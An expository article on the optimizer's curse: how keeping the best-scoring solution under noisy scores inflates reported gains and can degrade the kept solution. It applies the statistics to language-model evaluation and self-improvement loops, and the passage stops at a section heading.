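# The optimizer's curse in anytime searches that keep the best-scoring solution

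## Keeping the best-scoring solution when scores are noisy

An anytime search is a computer search that its user can stop at any moment and that returns the best solution it has found so far. It suits the kind of problem that *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys, where computing the optimal answer is infeasible or not worth the computation. For example, a depot that has to load a lorry with valuable cargo by six o'clock needs a good load by then, even if it isn't the most valuable one that fits. If the driver is late, the search can use the extra time to look for a better load.

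Many anytime searches repeat a short loop. The search holds a current solution, the incumbent, and proposes a new one, the candidate, often by altering the incumbent. It scores the candidate, compares that score with the incumbent's recorded score, and keeps the solution with the higher score. This rule is called greedy acceptance if any improvement in score, however small, is enough to replace the incumbent.

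A good deal of artificial intelligence research now uses the same loop. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) describes "autoresearch", in which a language model proposes changes to machine-learning code, runs a full training job for each and keeps the changes that improve the metric. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) finds this selection step in programs that rewrite a language model's instructions, in agents that edit their own memories and tools, and in systems that evolve computer code.

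When scores are exact, the incumbent can only improve or stay the same, so running the search longer never makes the result worse. For example, if a lorry load's score is the sum of its cargo's known prices, a higher-scoring load is always more valuable.

When scores are noisy, the best score on record still never falls, but the solution can get worse. Suppose the solution is an instruction for a language model, scored by the percentage of test questions the model answers correctly when it follows the instruction. The incumbent would get 70% right over the long run, but it was lucky on the test and has a recorded score of 73. A candidate that would get 68% right is luckier and scores 74, so the search replaces the incumbent with it. The best score on record rises by one point, while the solution's long-run accuracy falls by two. The recorded score never falls only because the search never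 accepts a lower one, so the user can't take this as evidence that the solution isn't getting worse. A user reading the log couldn't distinguish this swap from a real improvement.

### Where the error in a score comes from

The true quality of a solution is the value that its score estimates, usually its average performance on all the cases it will meet in future. What counts as error therefore depends on what the user wants to measure. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with published questions. If only those questions matter, the choice of questions contributes no error. In most tests, the questions represent a much larger population, and another equally good set would have given a different score.

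Wang calls this part of the error data noise. Suppose one model answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and another answers 52. If a model's long-run success rate is one half, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5, so a gap of two questions is no evidence that the second model is better. Rerunning the test does not help. If both models answer deterministically, they will score 50 and 52 every time. An anytime search has this problem because it normally scores every candidate on one fixed selection set, the test items whose scores decide what it keeps. The scores look exact because they repeat, and the error only shows up on different questions.

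Random draws are a second source of noise. A language model can answer the same question differently on each attempt, and Wang calls this variation prediction noise. The total variance is the sum of the variances of the two kinds of noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws. The standard deviation of accuracy was 5 to 15 percentage points. Accuracy varied most on two mathematics tests with 30 and 40 questions, where a single answer changes the score by about 3 points.

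When scoring a candidate requires training a model, the training adds noise to the score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe, changing only the seed. The usual error bar for its 1,000-question test, which accounts only for the choice of questions, was ±3.4 points. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

These errors can be large compared with the improvements a search is meant to find. Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers reduces the required gap to between 2 and 4 points.

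When there is no answer key, developers often use another language model as the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to choose the better of two answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and on one question the figure reached 56%. This is a stress test, because the judges are older models and Yagubyan deliberately picked pairs of similar quality. It is still relevant because a search that makes small edits to a good incumbent will mostly compare solutions of similar quality.

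Judges can also be consistently wrong. One of Yagubyan's two judges favoured the answer in first position on 21 of the 29 questions. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models, found that judges with highly repeatable verdicts often have a severe bias towards one position. Asking again averages out the random error but doesn't remove this bias.

### The optimizer's curse

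Random errors can do harm even if they average zero. Each score is then unbiased, meaning that overestimates and underestimates balance out on average, but the search reports its highest score rather than an average of its scores.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the resulting bias in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate. Selecting the highest estimate causes this bias even when every individual estimate is unbiased.

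Their simplest example has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. All three estimates fall below zero one time in eight, so the winner's score is positive the other seven times. Its expected score is 0.85. This excess scales with the standard deviation, so if three equally good options have scores with a standard deviation of 4 points, the winner's score will be too high by 3.4 points on average. The excess also grows with the number of options, reaching 1.54 standard deviations for ten.

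The general proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in a few lines. Call the option with the highest score W, for winner, and the option with the highest true value B, for best. Then

score(W) − value(W) ≥ score(W) − value(B) ≥ score(B) − value(B).

The first inequality holds because B is worth at least as much as W, so subtracting B's value leaves no more than subtracting W's. The second holds because W has the highest score. Over many repetitions of the measurement, with the true values fixed, the right-hand side averages zero because B is the same option whatever the scores are, and its score is unbiased. The left-hand side, the error in the winner's score, therefore averages zero or more.

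The proof does not require the errors to be normal, equal or independent. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, show that the bias is strictly positive whenever there is some chance of picking the wrong option. It can vanish if all options share the same error. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each either high or low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the winner's estimate is high 75% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the two is high. If the errors always agree, the winner's estimate is high only half of the time and the average error is zero. An unusually easy set of test questions that raises every candidate's score equally is an error of this second kind and gives no candidate an advantage.

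The proof assumes that the list of options is fixed before anyone measures them. This holds for an anytime search that tries solutions at random. In a search that builds each candidate from the incumbent, early scores influence which candidates appear later, so the proof doesn't apply and the theorem is only a guide.

Selection bias adds to any ordinary optimism in the estimates. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö consider four equally good options whose estimates average 0.5 too high, again with a standard deviation of 1. The winner's estimate is too high by 1.53 on average, of which 0.5 comes from optimism and 1.03 from selection. They then fitted a model to 5,610 decisions on transport infrastructure projects, which together overran their estimated costs by $2.77 billion. Only about 24% of the overrun came from systematically low estimates. Most of it came from choosing the projects that looked cheapest.

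The idea is older than the name "optimizer's curse". The economist Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traces it to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield who wrote about auctions of drilling rights in 1971. Even if oil companies estimate a tract's value correctly on average, the winner of the auction tends to be a company that estimated too high. The engineers remarked that a firm might feel fine after beating two or three rivals, but ill after beating fifty. *On Competitive Bidding* later formalized their hypothesis and showed that it held more generally than they had stated. In 1974 Brown applied the argument to a single firm that considers many investment projects and adopts a few. The adopted projects will tend to earn less than projected, even when the projections are unbiased across all the projects. In 1984 Harrison and March wrote about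 "postdecision surprise" and showed that decisions with many alternatives or great uncertainty will disappoint on average. Smith and Winkler's optimizer is like Brown's firm because it chooses among many estimates and has no rivals.

### A wrong report and a wrong choice

Inflation is the incumbent's recorded score minus its true quality. Overstatement is a search's recorded gain minus its true gain, and Hu and Tang point out that it equals the final solution's inflation minus the starting solution's. In the earlier example, the first instruction had a score of 73 and a true quality of 70, so its inflation was 3 points. Its replacement had a score of 74 and a true quality of 68, so its inflation was 6 points. The recorded gain was 1 point and the true change was a loss of 2, so the overstatement was 3 points, which equals the difference between the two inflations.

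Researchers cannot observe a solution's true quality directly, so they estimate it on a held-out set of test items that never influence what the search proposes or keeps. The held-out score also has errors, but the search did not select on them, so they do not bias it in the incumbent's favour. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) studied loops in which a language model edits training code, and found a widening gap between the gains inside the loop and the gains on held-out evaluations. Luck may not explain the whole gap, because the model also kept proposing the same kinds of change.

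A search can report an inflated score and still keep the right solution. In the example of the three worthless options, the winner's score is 0.85 too high, but choosing it does no harm because no better option was available. The statistician Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse*, describing the curse as an over-optimistic estimate of what a decision will yield and noting that the decision itself may be the best one available. If all the scores are equally noisy and nothing else is known about the options, the highest-scoring option is still the best bet.

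Smith and Winkler also varied the example by spacing the three true values a fixed gap apart. A simulation error made the inflation figures in their 2006 paper too low, so the table uses the values from their *Correction* (2007). The table's last column is calculated from the same set-up by multiplying the chance of each wrong pick by how much worse that option is than the best one.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Winner's inflation | Chance of picking the best | Average true value lost |
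|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

The inflation in the best score falls steadily as the options' true values become more different. The loss from picking the wrong option is zero when the true values are equal, rises as they begin to differ, and falls again once the differences are too large for noise to hide. A user cannot work out the loss from the inflation alone.

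Picking the highest score goes wrong more easily when some scores are noisier than others. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes ten closed boxes of gold coins. The first is labeled 50, which is exact. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and the highest label is 60. Whoever takes that box gets 15 coins fewer than expected and 5 fewer than the first box holds. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which discounts each estimate according to its noise, can reverse such a ranking. If the estimates are equally noisy and there is no other information, it lowers the reported number without changing the ranking.

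An anytime search has this kind of unevenness built in. The incumbent was selected for its high score, so that score is probably too high, while a new candidate's score has not yet been through any selection. In the example above, the search now holds an instruction with a true quality of 68 and a recorded score of 74. If the next candidate has a true quality of 72 and also scores 72, the search will reject it and keep a solution that is worse than both the candidate and the instruction the search started with.

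## How the bias grows with the number of candidates

The longer an anytime search runs, the more candidates it scores, and each one is another chance for a lucky score. How fast the overestimate of the incumbent's value grows depends on how noisy the scores are and how much the candidates' true values differ.

### The normal model

Suppose a search proposes candidates at random, without regard to earlier scores, and keeps the one with the highest score. After N proposals, the incumbent is the highest-scoring candidate of the N, regardless of their order.

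The true quality of each candidate is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Its score is the true quality plus an independent normal error with mean zero and standard deviation e. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have mean m and standard deviation √(s² + e²). Each score is therefore m plus √(s² + e²) times a standard normal draw, and

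expected best score = m + κ_N √(s² + e²),

where κ_N is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws.

To find the inflation, take a candidate that scored x. Its lead over the average, x − m, is partly quality and partly error. Both parts are normal with mean zero, and on average they contribute to the lead in proportion to their variances. The expected error is therefore (x − m) e²/(s² + e²). The other candidates' lower scores don't change this, because their qualities and errors are independent of this candidate's. The winner's expected lead is κ_N √(s² + e²), so

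expected inflation = κ_N e²/√(s² + e²).

The rest of the lead, κ_N s²/√(s² + e²), is real quality.

The reliability, h² = s²/(s² + e²), is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. The inflation is a share 1 − h² of the winner's lead, whatever the value of N. If quality and error have equal spreads, half of the lead is luck, whether the search has scored ten candidates or a thousand. The inflation still grows with N because the lead grows. The table shows this growth for m = 0 and s = e = 1, along with √(2 ln N), a common approximation to κ_N.

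| N | κ_N | √(2 ln N) | Expected best score | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Most of the inflation builds up early in the search. A search that stops after 10 candidates already has 61% of the inflation it would have after 100, and 47% of what it would have after 1000. Stopping a long search sooner therefore does little to reduce the inflation.

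These figures are averages over many searches. In a single search with ten candidates, the inflation has a mean of 1.09 and a standard deviation of about 0.8, so some searches end with an incumbent whose score is below its true value.

### Calculating κ_N

Ben-Haim derives the distribution of the highest score from a simple observation. The maximum of N draws is below x only if every draw is below x. For standard normal draws this has probability Φ(x)^N, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and its average is

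κ_N = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs over all x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives code that evaluates this integral numerically. Exact expressions exist for a few small N. Michelen (2019), in *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls*, lists them for N up to 5, starting with 1/√π for two draws and 3/(2√π) for three, and notes that there appears to be no known formula for general N. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the values up to N = 200.

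The expression √(2 ln N) is popular because it is so simple, but it is really an upper bound. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof. For any positive number δ, the exponential of δ times the largest draw is one of the N exponentials exp(δX₁), ..., exp(δX_N), so it can't exceed their sum. Each of these exponentials averages exp(δ²/2), so the sum averages N exp(δ²/2). Jensen's inequality says that the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so exp(δκ_N) is at most N exp(δ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by δ gives

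κ_N ≤ (ln N)/δ + δ/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at δ = √(2 ln N), where it equals √(2 ln N).

The proof adds up all N exponentials when only the largest one matters, so the bound is too high. It exceeds κ_N by 0.61 at N = 2 and still by 0.48 at N = 1000. The relative error is largest when there are few candidates, because κ_N is then small. The bound is more than twice the true value for two candidates, 39% too high for ten, 15% too high for a thousand and about 5% too high even for ten billion. In SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data*, the statistician Rick Wicklin reports seeing researchers use approximations of this kind for samples as small as 50 or 100, and advises against it.

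The next term in the expansion removes most of the error. According to *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), this term lowers √(2 ln N) by (ln ln N + ln 4π − 2γ)/√(8 ln N), where γ is about 0.577. The result is 1.63 for ten candidates and 2.56 for a hundred. For a quick calculation, Blom's 1958 formula is even more accurate. It uses the point below which a standard normal draw falls with probability (N − 0.375)/(N + 0.25), which gives 1.55 and 2.50.

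The bound holds however the candidates' errors are related, because its proof does not assume independence. If N fixed candidates have normal errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 4 points, the winner's expected inflation is at most 4√(2 ln N) points. For 100 candidates, that is 12.1 points. If the candidates are equally good and their errors are independent, the actual figure is 10.0 points.

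### An improvement curve from pure noise

A user watching the search sees a sequence of incumbents, each with a higher score than every candidate before it. Such scores are called records, and the theory of records predicts how many there will be.

The theory, which Godrèche, Majumdar and Schehr (2017), in *Record statistics of a strongly correlated time series*, review, starts from a symmetry. If the scores are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of the first k scores is equally likely to be the highest. The k-th score is therefore a record with probability 1/k, and the expected number of records among N scores, counting the first, is

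1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N.

If candidates' scores are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the search finds a new best score an average of 2.9 times in 10 candidates, 5.2 times in 100 and 7.5 times in 1000, counting the first candidate. These averages do not depend on the shape of the distribution.

Suppose a search tries 100 instructions for a language model, each of which would get exactly 70% of questions right in the long run, and each score has an independent error of 4 points. The first incumbent has an expected score of 70. The search then replaces the incumbent about four times, and the final one has an expected score of 80. The final instruction is no better than the first, but a plot of the best score climbs in steps, with longer flat stretches as the search goes on.

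The curve also flattens, here only because each new score has more old ones to beat. On average, the search sets about 2.3 new records from its 11th to its 100th candidate, and another 2.3 from its 101st to its 1000th. Users may mistake this slowdown for the diminishing returns of a search that has already found the easy improvements.

Counting improvements in the best score does not help separate luck from progress. In the model, the expected number of improvements is the same whether the variation in scores is all error or all real differences between candidates. Five improvements among 100 candidates is equally typical in both cases.

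The count also varies a lot between searches. Its variance is the sum of 1/k − 1/k² for k from 1 to N, which gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for N = 100. A count of three or eight records would therefore be unremarkable. A much larger count would suggest that later candidates tend to score higher than earlier ones. Godrèche and colleagues mention sport as an example, because better nutrition and equipment raise average performance over time.

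Small tests produce fewer records than the formula predicts because they have few possible scores. A test with 16 questions has only 17 possible scores, so a candidate will often tie with the incumbent. *Rounding Effects in Record Statistics* (2012) finds that ties reduce the number of new records. If the scores also have an upper limit, the number of records stays finite however long the series runs. Under greedy acceptance, a search can never replace an incumbent that has answered all 16 questions correctly, even if the incumbent was lucky.

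### Real differences between candidates

Inflation falls as the candidates' true qualities vary more, because the search then selects more on quality and less on luck. With ten candidates and a standard deviation of 1 in the scoring error, the expected inflation is 1.54 if the candidates are equally good, 1.09 if their true qualities have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.49 if their true qualities have a standard deviation of 3.

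Smith and Winkler's example with three options a fixed gap apart shows the same effect, but it is weaker than in their original figures. The table compares the original and corrected figures. Its last column applies the normal model to three candidates, with s equal to the gap so that the sample variance of the true values is, on average, the same as in the example.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Inflation as published in 2006 | Corrected inflation | Normal model with s equal to the gap |
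|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 2.4 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

Small differences in quality hardly help. At a gap of 0.4, the inflation is 0.78, compared with 0.85 for three identical options.

For larger differences, the normal model predicts more inflation than the example with fixed gaps. With fixed gaps, the best candidate always leads the next by the full gap, and noise almost never overturns a large enough lead. In the normal model, random draws sometimes put the two best candidates close together, and then noise determines which scores higher. A search can't control how its best candidates are spaced, so the slower decline in the last column is probably the better guide.

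### Larger test samples

In a search, it is easier to measure candidates more precisely than to make them more different. If a candidate answers 70% of all possible questions correctly, its score on n random questions has an error variance of 0.7 × 0.3/n. With 100 questions, the standard deviation is 4.6 percentage points.

Suppose the search scores 100 candidates, each on its own random set of questions, and their true qualities have a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected inflation is 10.5 points with 100 questions per candidate, 4.3 with 400 and 1.4 with 1600.

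The first fourfold increase in questions divides the inflation by 2.4 and the second divides it by 3.0. When error is much larger than the real differences, the inflation is close to κ_N e, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. When the real differences are much larger, it is close to κ_N e²/s, which is inversely proportional to the number of questions itself. The same proportional increase in questions therefore removes a larger share of the inflation when the test is fairly precise.

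Using more questions to score each candidate can also offset a longer search. If all the candidates are equally good, a search that tries 100 of them needs about 2.7 times as many questions per candidate to have the same inflation as a search that tries 10.

### Error that all candidates share

Most searches score every candidate on the same questions, so the candidates share part of their error. Only the error that differs between candidates can give one an advantage over the others.

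Hu and Tang build this into a model of a loop that draws K candidates from the incumbent and measures each one's gain over it. They write the measured gain of candidate k as

measured gain = true gain + c + η_k.

The true gains are independent normal draws with standard deviation s. The error c is the same for all K candidates, because they face the same questions and the same incumbent. The error η_k belongs to candidate k alone, and is normal with mean zero and standard deviation e_η. Their Proposition 1 states that the gain of the best-measured candidate exceeds its true gain by an average of

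κ_K e_η²/√(s² + e_η²) + E[c],

where E[c] is the average of the shared error. The proof subtracts c from every measured gain, which leaves the ranking unchanged. What remains is the basic model, with e_η in place of e. The shared error then adds its own average, which is zero if the loop draws a fresh selection set for the decision.

In the example with 100 questions, the error variance of 21 (in squared percentage points) assumes that each candidate answers a separate sample of questions. Now suppose all the candidates answer the same questions, and any two of them typically differ in correctness on 10 of the 100. If two candidates are equally accurate, the difference between their scores has a variance of about 10. Half of that, 5, is each candidate's own error variance, and the remaining 16 of the 21 is shared by all the candidates. The expected overstatement for 100 candidates falls from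 10.5 points to 4.2.

In Hu and Tang's runs, the candidate-specific part made up roughly 44% to 60% of the error variance in measured gains. If that share is half, and s and the total error are both 1, the overstatement for four candidates falls from 0.73 to 0.42.

Near-copies add even less to the bias. If equally good candidates have errors with a correlation of 0.9, a thousand of them produce about as much inflation as four with independent errors. The number of candidates in the log can therefore be a poor guide to the bias when a search mostly makes small edits.

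Putting the full error of a score into the formula for independent errors overestimates the inflation. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) describes a similar problem with its own upper limit on the bias. The shared part of positively correlated errors cancels in the score differences that decide the selection, but it still counts towards the total variance used to calculate that limit. A search has to keep each candidate's answer to each question so that it can estimate the relevant error from how much the candidates differ.

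Error shared by all candidates does not affect which one wins, but it does affect the reported gain. On a fresh selection set, it makes some reported gains too high and others too low. On a reused set, it may not average to zero, because the incumbent's luck is subtracted from every measured gain.

Proposition 1 also describes the candidate with the best measured score before the loop decides whether to accept it. Greedy acceptance selects again, and it can inflate the measured gain even when there is only one candidate and κ_K is zero. Hu and Tang consider a single edit that makes the solution worse by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement error. The loop accepts the edit only if the error exceeds one standard deviation, and the error then averages 1.53 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 4 points, the loop accepts such an edit 16% of the time and logs an average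 gain of about 2 points, although the edit lowers the true score by 4.

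## When the kept solution's true quality rises, stalls or falls

The kept solution's true quality can rise even when its score greatly overstates it. Whether a longer search is worthwhile depends on the average true quality of candidates with a given score.

Let r(v) be the expected true quality of a candidate that scored v. Suppose all candidates are of one kind, meaning their true qualities and errors are independent draws from the same distributions. After N candidates, the incumbent is the one with the highest score, V_N. Its expected true quality is r(V_N), because the other candidates' scores carry no information about it. Another candidate can raise the highest score but can't lower it, so if r never decreases as v rises, a longer search can't lower the incumbent's expected true quality.

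This holds on average over many searches, but a single replacement can still make the kept solution worse. In the earlier example, each candidate answers its own 100 questions and true qualities have a standard deviation of 2 points. A candidate that scores 2 points higher than the incumbent is truly better by only 0.3 points on average, and has a 45% chance of being worse.

### Normal error

In the normal model, r is a straight line. A candidate keeps a share h² of its lead over the average:

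r(v) = m + h²(v − m).

The line slopes upwards whenever candidates differ at all, so more search helps. The winner's expected lead is κ_N √(s² + e²), which gives

expected true quality of the incumbent = m + h² κ_N √(s² + e²).

The table applies this to the example with 100 questions per candidate, where h² is 0.16. All figures are points above the average candidate.

| Candidates | Recorded best | Incumbent's true quality | True quality if scores were exact |
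|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 1000 | 16.2 | 2.6 | 6.5 |

The recorded best is far too high, but the true quality also rises. The noisy search achieves a share h, here 40%, of what an exact search would. This share is the square root of the reliability, so the search is useful even when the test is rather unreliable. If s is zero, all candidates are equally good and true quality stays at m however long the search runs.

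More generally, r never decreases if the error is independent of true quality and has a log-concave density f, meaning that the graph of log f never curves upwards. The normal density is log-concave because its logarithm is a downward parabola. The uniform, logistic and double exponential densities are also log-concave.

Comparing two possible true qualities, a and a higher one b, shows why. A score of v means an error of v − b if the quality is b, and v − a if it is a. The score therefore multiplies the odds of b against a by f(v − b)/f(v − a). As v increases, the logarithm of this ratio changes at a rate equal to the slope of ln f at v − b minus its slope at v − a. Since v − b is smaller than v − a and the slope of ln f never increases from left to right, this rate is never negative. A higher score therefore never lowers the odds of the better quality. This holds for every pair, so the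 expected quality can't fall, however true quality varies between candidates.

The same reasoning works for percentage scores, even though the size of their error depends on the true quality. If a candidate answers k of n random questions correctly, the odds that its true success rate is b rather than a lower rate a are multiplied by (b/a)^k ((1−b)/(1−a))^(n−k), which increases with k. The kept solution's true quality therefore doesn't fall on average if the search gives every candidate its own random sample of the same size and the candidates are of one kind.

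AI safety researchers call this mild form of the problem regressional Goodhart. The name comes from Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, which people usually quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In the regressional case, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting on the measure also selects for the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest players will tend to be good, but less exceptional at basketball than in height.

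Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. But in their simple model with normally distributed noise, a higher cut-off on the measure still selects for a higher value of the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if true value has no upper limit and the independent error has tails that shrink faster than any exponential, the average true value of options scoring above a threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. In this form, regressional Goodhart makes a search's true gains smaller than its logged gains, but it doesn't make the search harmful.

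For a search to do harm on average, something in these assumptions has to fail.

### Candidates with unequal noise

Suppose the incumbent is worth exactly 1 and its score is exact. Every challenger is worth 0, and its score has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. A challenger scores above 1 with probability 0.159, so the incumbent is still kept after N challengers with probability 0.841^N. Because every challenger is worth 0, this is also the expected true quality of the kept solution.

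| Challengers | Expected true quality | Expected recorded best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 1.87 |

The errors are normal, but the guarantee doesn't apply because the incumbent and the challengers are of different kinds. A score of 1 means a true quality of 1 for the incumbent, while a score of 2 means a true quality of 0 for a challenger. Greedy acceptance compares the scores without accounting for this difference.

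This can easily happen when a developer measures the starting solution carefully but gives each new candidate only a quick test. Suppose the starting solution gets 80% right on a very large test, and challengers with a true success rate of 70% each answer 20 random questions. Each challenger has about an 11% chance of scoring above 80%. After ten challengers, there is a 68% chance that the search has discarded the better starting solution.

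Unequal noise can also make the kept solution worse within a single pool of candidates. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies a language model that answers a question n times, with a second model scoring the answers. Scores are normally distributed, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. If correct answers score higher on average (μ_c > μ_w), picking the highest score works at first. But if the scores of wrong answers vary more (σ_w > σ_c), the very highest scores will all belong to wrong answers once n is large enough.

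For example, suppose that half of the answers are correct. Correct answers score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The probability that an answer is correct then peaks at 69%, at a score of 1.8. It falls to 37% at a score of 4 and to 2% at a score of 6.

Yano and colleagues estimate where the trouble starts by approximating the highest score in each group as its mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. The two are equal at

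n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

In the example, n* is about 7. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25 instead of 1.5, n* is about 3,000, so a small change in the noise can determine whether the problem ever matters. The formula is only a rough guide, and it places the crossing too early because √(2 ln n) is too high for small n. If κ_N replaces √(2 ln n), the average maxima in the first example cross at about 27 answers of each type.

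### Rare, very large errors

Heavy-tailed error can make the kept solution's true quality fall even if all candidates are of one kind. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution, whose density is 1/(π(1 + x²)). It looks like a bell curve near the centre, but its tails shrink so slowly that it has no finite variance.

Suppose that true quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score adds a Cauchy error. A candidate with a moderately high score is probably good. But a score of 100 is almost certainly the result of a huge error, because no plausible true quality could account for it. We then learn almost nothing about the candidate from its score, so r(v), our best guess of its true quality, is close to the average. r(v) rises to 0.75 at a score of 2.5, then falls to 0.44 at 5 and 0.20 at 10. For large scores it is close to 2/v.

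The incumbent's expected true quality also rises and then falls as the search continues, because more candidates mean higher top scores. It peaks at 0.45 after six candidates, then drops to 0.41 after ten and 0.06 after a hundred. With normal error of standard deviation 1, it instead rises from 1.09 after ten candidates to 1.77 after a hundred.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same set-up, in which the score is the goal plus an independent discrepancy. Normally distributed discrepancies produce only a weak effect. If the discrepancy has a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

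Test scores between 0 and 100 can't have a Cauchy error, but a bug in the scoring program can have much the same effect. If the program mistakenly gives full marks to 1% of candidates, whatever their quality, the search has a 63% chance of encountering at least one such candidate in the first 100. From then on it holds a candidate of average quality with a perfect score, and greedy acceptance will never replace it.

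In this example the large errors are unrelated to quality, so the incumbent's true quality falls back only to the average. If broken candidates are the most likely to trigger the bug, however, r(v) at the highest scores lies below the average, and the user would have done better to pick a candidate at random.

### Proposals that mostly do harm

Once the incumbent is fairly good, most changes to it make it worse. Hu and Tang found that when language models rewrote their own instructions, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round improved on the incumbent.

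Suppose every proposed change lowers true quality by 4 points, like the edit in the earlier example. With a standard deviation of 4 points in the measured gain, greedy acceptance let through 16% of such edits, at an apparent gain of about 2 points each. If the search scores the incumbent and the candidate on fresh questions in every round, it accepts about eight changes in 50 rounds. The logged gains add up to 17 points, but the solution has become 32 points worse.

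Hu and Tang state the general result as their Proposition 3. In each round the search draws K candidates, all with the same harmful effect μ < 0, and measures them on a fresh selection set. It accepts one with probability

p = Pr[c + e_η max(Z_1, ..., Z_K) > |μ|],

where c and e_η stand for the shared and candidate-specific errors as before, and the Z's are independent standard normal draws. True quality then falls by an average of |μ|p per round, and every accepted change shows a positive gain.

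More candidates per round speed up the decline. If half the error variance is shared, moving from one candidate per round to four raises the acceptance rate in the example from 16% to 37%. A larger selection set slows the decline. With four times as many questions, the standard deviation falls to 2 points, and a search with one candidate per round accepts it only 2.3% of the time.

Hu and Tang describe this as regressional Goodhart. The noise is of that type, but the decline also requires the search to keep proposing changes that are worse than the solution it holds, and to treat their scores as equally trustworthy. Like the challengers above, these candidates differ in kind from the incumbent.

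### Lock-in

Most searches compare every later candidate with the incumbent's stored score rather than using fresh questions. The incumbent's lucky error then stays in the comparison, and a candidate has to make up for it to replace the incumbent. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in.

Lock-in can protect a search from harmful proposals. Suppose again that each change lowers true quality by 4 points, and that the starting solution's score is exact while each candidate's score has an independent error of 4 points. The first candidate again has a 16% chance of acceptance. Once the search accepts a harmful change, the incumbent's score is inflated by about 6 points on average, the sum of the apparent gain of 2 and the real loss of 4. The next candidate's error must exceed this inflation plus its own loss of 4 points, so its chance of acceptance averages only 0.9%. In 50 rounds, the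 search usually accepts one or two harmful changes and loses about 5 points on average, compared with 32 when it uses fresh questions.

The same threshold also blocks real improvements. If the incumbent's stored score is inflated by 6 points, a candidate that is truly 5 points better has about a 40% chance of acceptance. If the two were compared on fresh questions, with an error of 4 points in the measured gain, the chance would be 89%. A search that uses stored scores is therefore likely to stall, while one that uses fresh scores can keep getting better or worse. Stalling is the better outcome if most proposals are harmful, but it may not be if some are substantial improvements.

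These figures assume that each candidate's luck is independent of the incumbent's. A slightly altered copy of the incumbent that answers the same questions will get most of the same ones right, so it shares much of the incumbent's lucky error and has a lower threshold to clear. Hu and Tang's propositions cover only fresh questions, so they do not give the size of this effect when questions are reused.

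### Choosing among answers with a learned reward model

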